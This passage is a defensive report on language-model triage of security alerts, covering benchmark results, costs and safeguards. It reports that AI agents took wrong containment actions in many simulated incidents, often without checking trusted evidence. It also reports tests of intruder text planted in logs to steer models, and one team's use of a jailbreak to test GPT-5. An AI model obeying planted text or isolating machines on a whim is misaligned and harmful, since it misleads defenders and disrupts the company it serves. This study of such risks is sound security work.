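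The drop in missed attacks must come from the first agent's better evidence-gathering rather than from the debate between the agents. The third agent overruled the first agent 31 times, and each time it stopped a false escalation.

The test also has a serious weakness, because two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated alerts from those two rules and closed everything else would have beaten AIDA without using a language model. On a real website, ordinary visitors cause such errors too. A second, more varied scenario provides better evidence, though it tested AIDA on only 20 attack alerts. AIDA caught 19 of them and escalated two harmless alerts.

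Models score higher when someone has already selected the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave models 135 alerts, each with a short recording of the relevant traffic. GPT-5 recognised 52 of the 55 real attacks and all 80 false alarms. Some of the recordings came from CICIDS2017, which contains labelling errors.

Full investigations were harder for language models. Jajodia and colleagues tested 11 models on 25 training incidents with 229 questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, answering about 82% of the questions correctly, but it got every question right in only eight incidents. An early mistake could lead to others, because a model that fails to extract a malicious file can't answer later questions about it. The provider's usage policy also interfered with testing GPT-5, so the team used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's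 restrictions, to complete the test. A company that followed the policy might get worse results.

The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only four of the incidents, so progress was fast. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and models from late 2026 may do much better.

### What vendors report

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) contains 794 simulated cloud cases derived from 129 real incident patterns. Amazon Web Services tested its own investigation agent on these cases. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, but it rejected fewer than half of the false alarms for malicious files. It also found 41.9% of the facts that experts expected an investigator to discover beyond those in the alert. This measure is useful because a model can reach the right decision by merely restating the alert.

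Begimher and colleagues say that experienced human analysts typically recognise 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. Those figures come from operational records of analysts working under time pressure on different cases, so they don't show that the agent would outperform them in a direct comparison.

*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 74 simulated attacks published by the security vendor Legion. Different kinds of agent found 82% to 88% of the addresses and other identifiers connected with an attack, but 28% to 39% of the identifiers they reported were wrong. Tripling the number of misleading harmless events barely changed the results.

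The next table applies the published rates to the hypothetical cluster's daily queue of 90 true and 5,000 false alerts. The rates come from different tests, which had a much higher share of attacks than a real queue, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Who sorts the alerts first | True alerts sent to analysts | False alerts sent to analysts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 90 | 5,000 |
| GPT-4.1, simplest method | 54 | 5 |
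| AIDA | 87 | 59 |
| Amazon's agent | 87 | 1,330 |

Ten analysts who pick alerts at random reach 17 that are true attacks. Even with a model that misses two in five attack alerts, they would reach three times as many. Amazon's agent would still send them more alerts than they could read.

However, a model may miss the same kind of attack every time, unlike people who pick alerts at random, whose misses are also random. AIDA missed all three alerts about scans for open services. Three alerts are too few to prove a pattern, but an intruder who used only the kinds of attack a model always misses could go unnoticed for months.

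### Text written by the intruder

An intruder chooses some of the text in security records, such as file names, web requests and e-mails, and may include instructions or false explanations meant for the language model. If the intruder controls the engineer's account, they can write the message about moving model B.

Barnes tested whether text planted in logs and e-mails could steer a model into taking an action, using 40 simulated incidents for each of four models. Crude commands succeeded in 0% to 7% of cases, and text tailored to the situation in 15% to 25%. Text that persuades a model to close an alert could be more useful to an intruder than text that prompts an action. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge manipulated evidence as a risk but do not report a test of it.

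A triage model has to read this material to do its job, so the safeguards limit the effect the text can have. The model can be given read-only tools for searching records. The software can label each item with who could have written it, and keep an alert open if the only grounds for closing it are text that the suspect account could have written. For server 17, the engineer's message would count only if a second person had approved the move in a system that the engineer can't edit.

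### Closed alerts and wrong answers

False escalations annoy analysts, who then correct them, but false closures produce no complaint. In tests by Jajodia and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 11.5% of the questions wrongly and gave up on only 1.6%. Stated confidence is not much help either. In one of Tsegai and colleagues' examples, the first agent reported 95% confidence that a series of ordinary mail logins was an attack.

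Staff can recheck a random sample of closures, but this finds mistakes slowly when the model makes few. AIDA would close about 4,940 of the cluster's alerts a day, including three true ones. An analyst who rechecked 100 closures a day would find a mistake about once every 18 days.

Planted tests reveal a model's miss rate sooner. If staff mix 50 harmless staged attacks into a week's alerts, a model that misses 3% will close one or two of them, and a model that misses 40% will close about 20. The result applies only to the kinds of attack staff thought to stage. The company should also keep the evidence for each closure, so that a person or a better model can reopen the case later.

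### Access and shared weaknesses

A triage model needs to read records that contain passwords, customer data and details of the company's defences. Using a hosted model means sending all of this to another company, which running the model in-house avoids. An intruder who takes over the triage system can also use it to search the records easily. To limit this risk, the company can give the model its own read-only account, log its searches, and replace each password or key with a label before the model reads it. Each password or key should always get the same label, so that the model can still recognise when one stolen key appears in two places.

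At an AI company, the intruder and the analyst may be copies of the same model, so a false explanation that convinces one might also convince the other. Using another developer's model for triage is a sensible precaution, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 disagreed on only two of the 300 alerts that both judged within AIDA. Each missed four attacks, and at least three of those must have been the same. The errors probably came partly from the evidence that both models saw. A fixed rule about which files a program may read, or a person who checks the original records, adds more independence than a second model reading the same summary.

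### Automatic shutdown

The argument for letting a model act without waiting for a person is that it can respond faster. If the model takes 13 seconds to judge the alert about server 17 and then cuts the connection, about 18% of the file has been transferred, compared with nearly 80% if an analyst checks the alert for ten minutes first.

The argument against letting models respond to alerts themselves is that they act too readily. In Barnes's simulation, the agents could isolate a machine, block an internet domain or reset a user's account. All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also took at least one wrong action in 45% to 82.5% of incidents. GPT-5.2 acted in every incident, on average at the fourth of 15 steps, and took at least one wrong action in 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and took at least one wrong action in 45%, but it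 took no action in 37.5%.

These tests were small and used models that are no longer the newest, and the scoring didn't penalise a model for failing to act. Still, the agents checked trusted evidence about a target before only 38% to 54% of their actions. Software could enforce that check by rejecting any action against a machine or account the agent hasn't investigated.

Whether to act automatically depends on three quantities: the probability p that the alert is real, the extra loss B that the company avoids by not waiting for a person, and the cost C of acting on a false alert. Acting at once is worthwhile on average if

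p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

Suppose immediate action would save $1 million if the alert about server 17 is real. Cutting one connection costs $1,000 if the alert is false, because an engineer has to restart a copy, so the company should cut it if the probability of theft is above 0.1%. Shutting down the whole service costs $2 million if the alert is false, so the probability would have to be above 67%. A model that is good enough to decide whether to cut a connection may be far from good enough to decide whether to shut down the service.

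An intruder may deliberately cause false alerts, which the formula does not account for. If a suspicious file name is enough to shut down a service, anyone who can upload a file can cause an outage. Shutting down a machine can also destroy evidence in its memory. If the software automatically blocked every address in the reports that Amouyal and colleagues tested, roughly a third of the blocked addresses could be harmless.

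The actions best suited to automation are narrow and easy to reverse, such as cutting one new connection, suspending one credential or pausing one container without deleting it. Pausing a test of AI agents also qualifies, because no customer depends on the test and researchers can resume it later. An automatic pause on 27 June 2026 would have stopped OpenAI's ExploitGym run without anyone on call having to overrule a research team.

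For larger actions, the model can prepare the evidence and page someone with the authority to decide. The company can also cap automatic blocks per hour, so that one bad rule or a deceived model can't disconnect the whole cluster. Some blocks could expire after 30 minutes unless a person confirms them. Expiry limits the harm from a mistaken block, but it also lets a real intruder back in if nobody answers the page.
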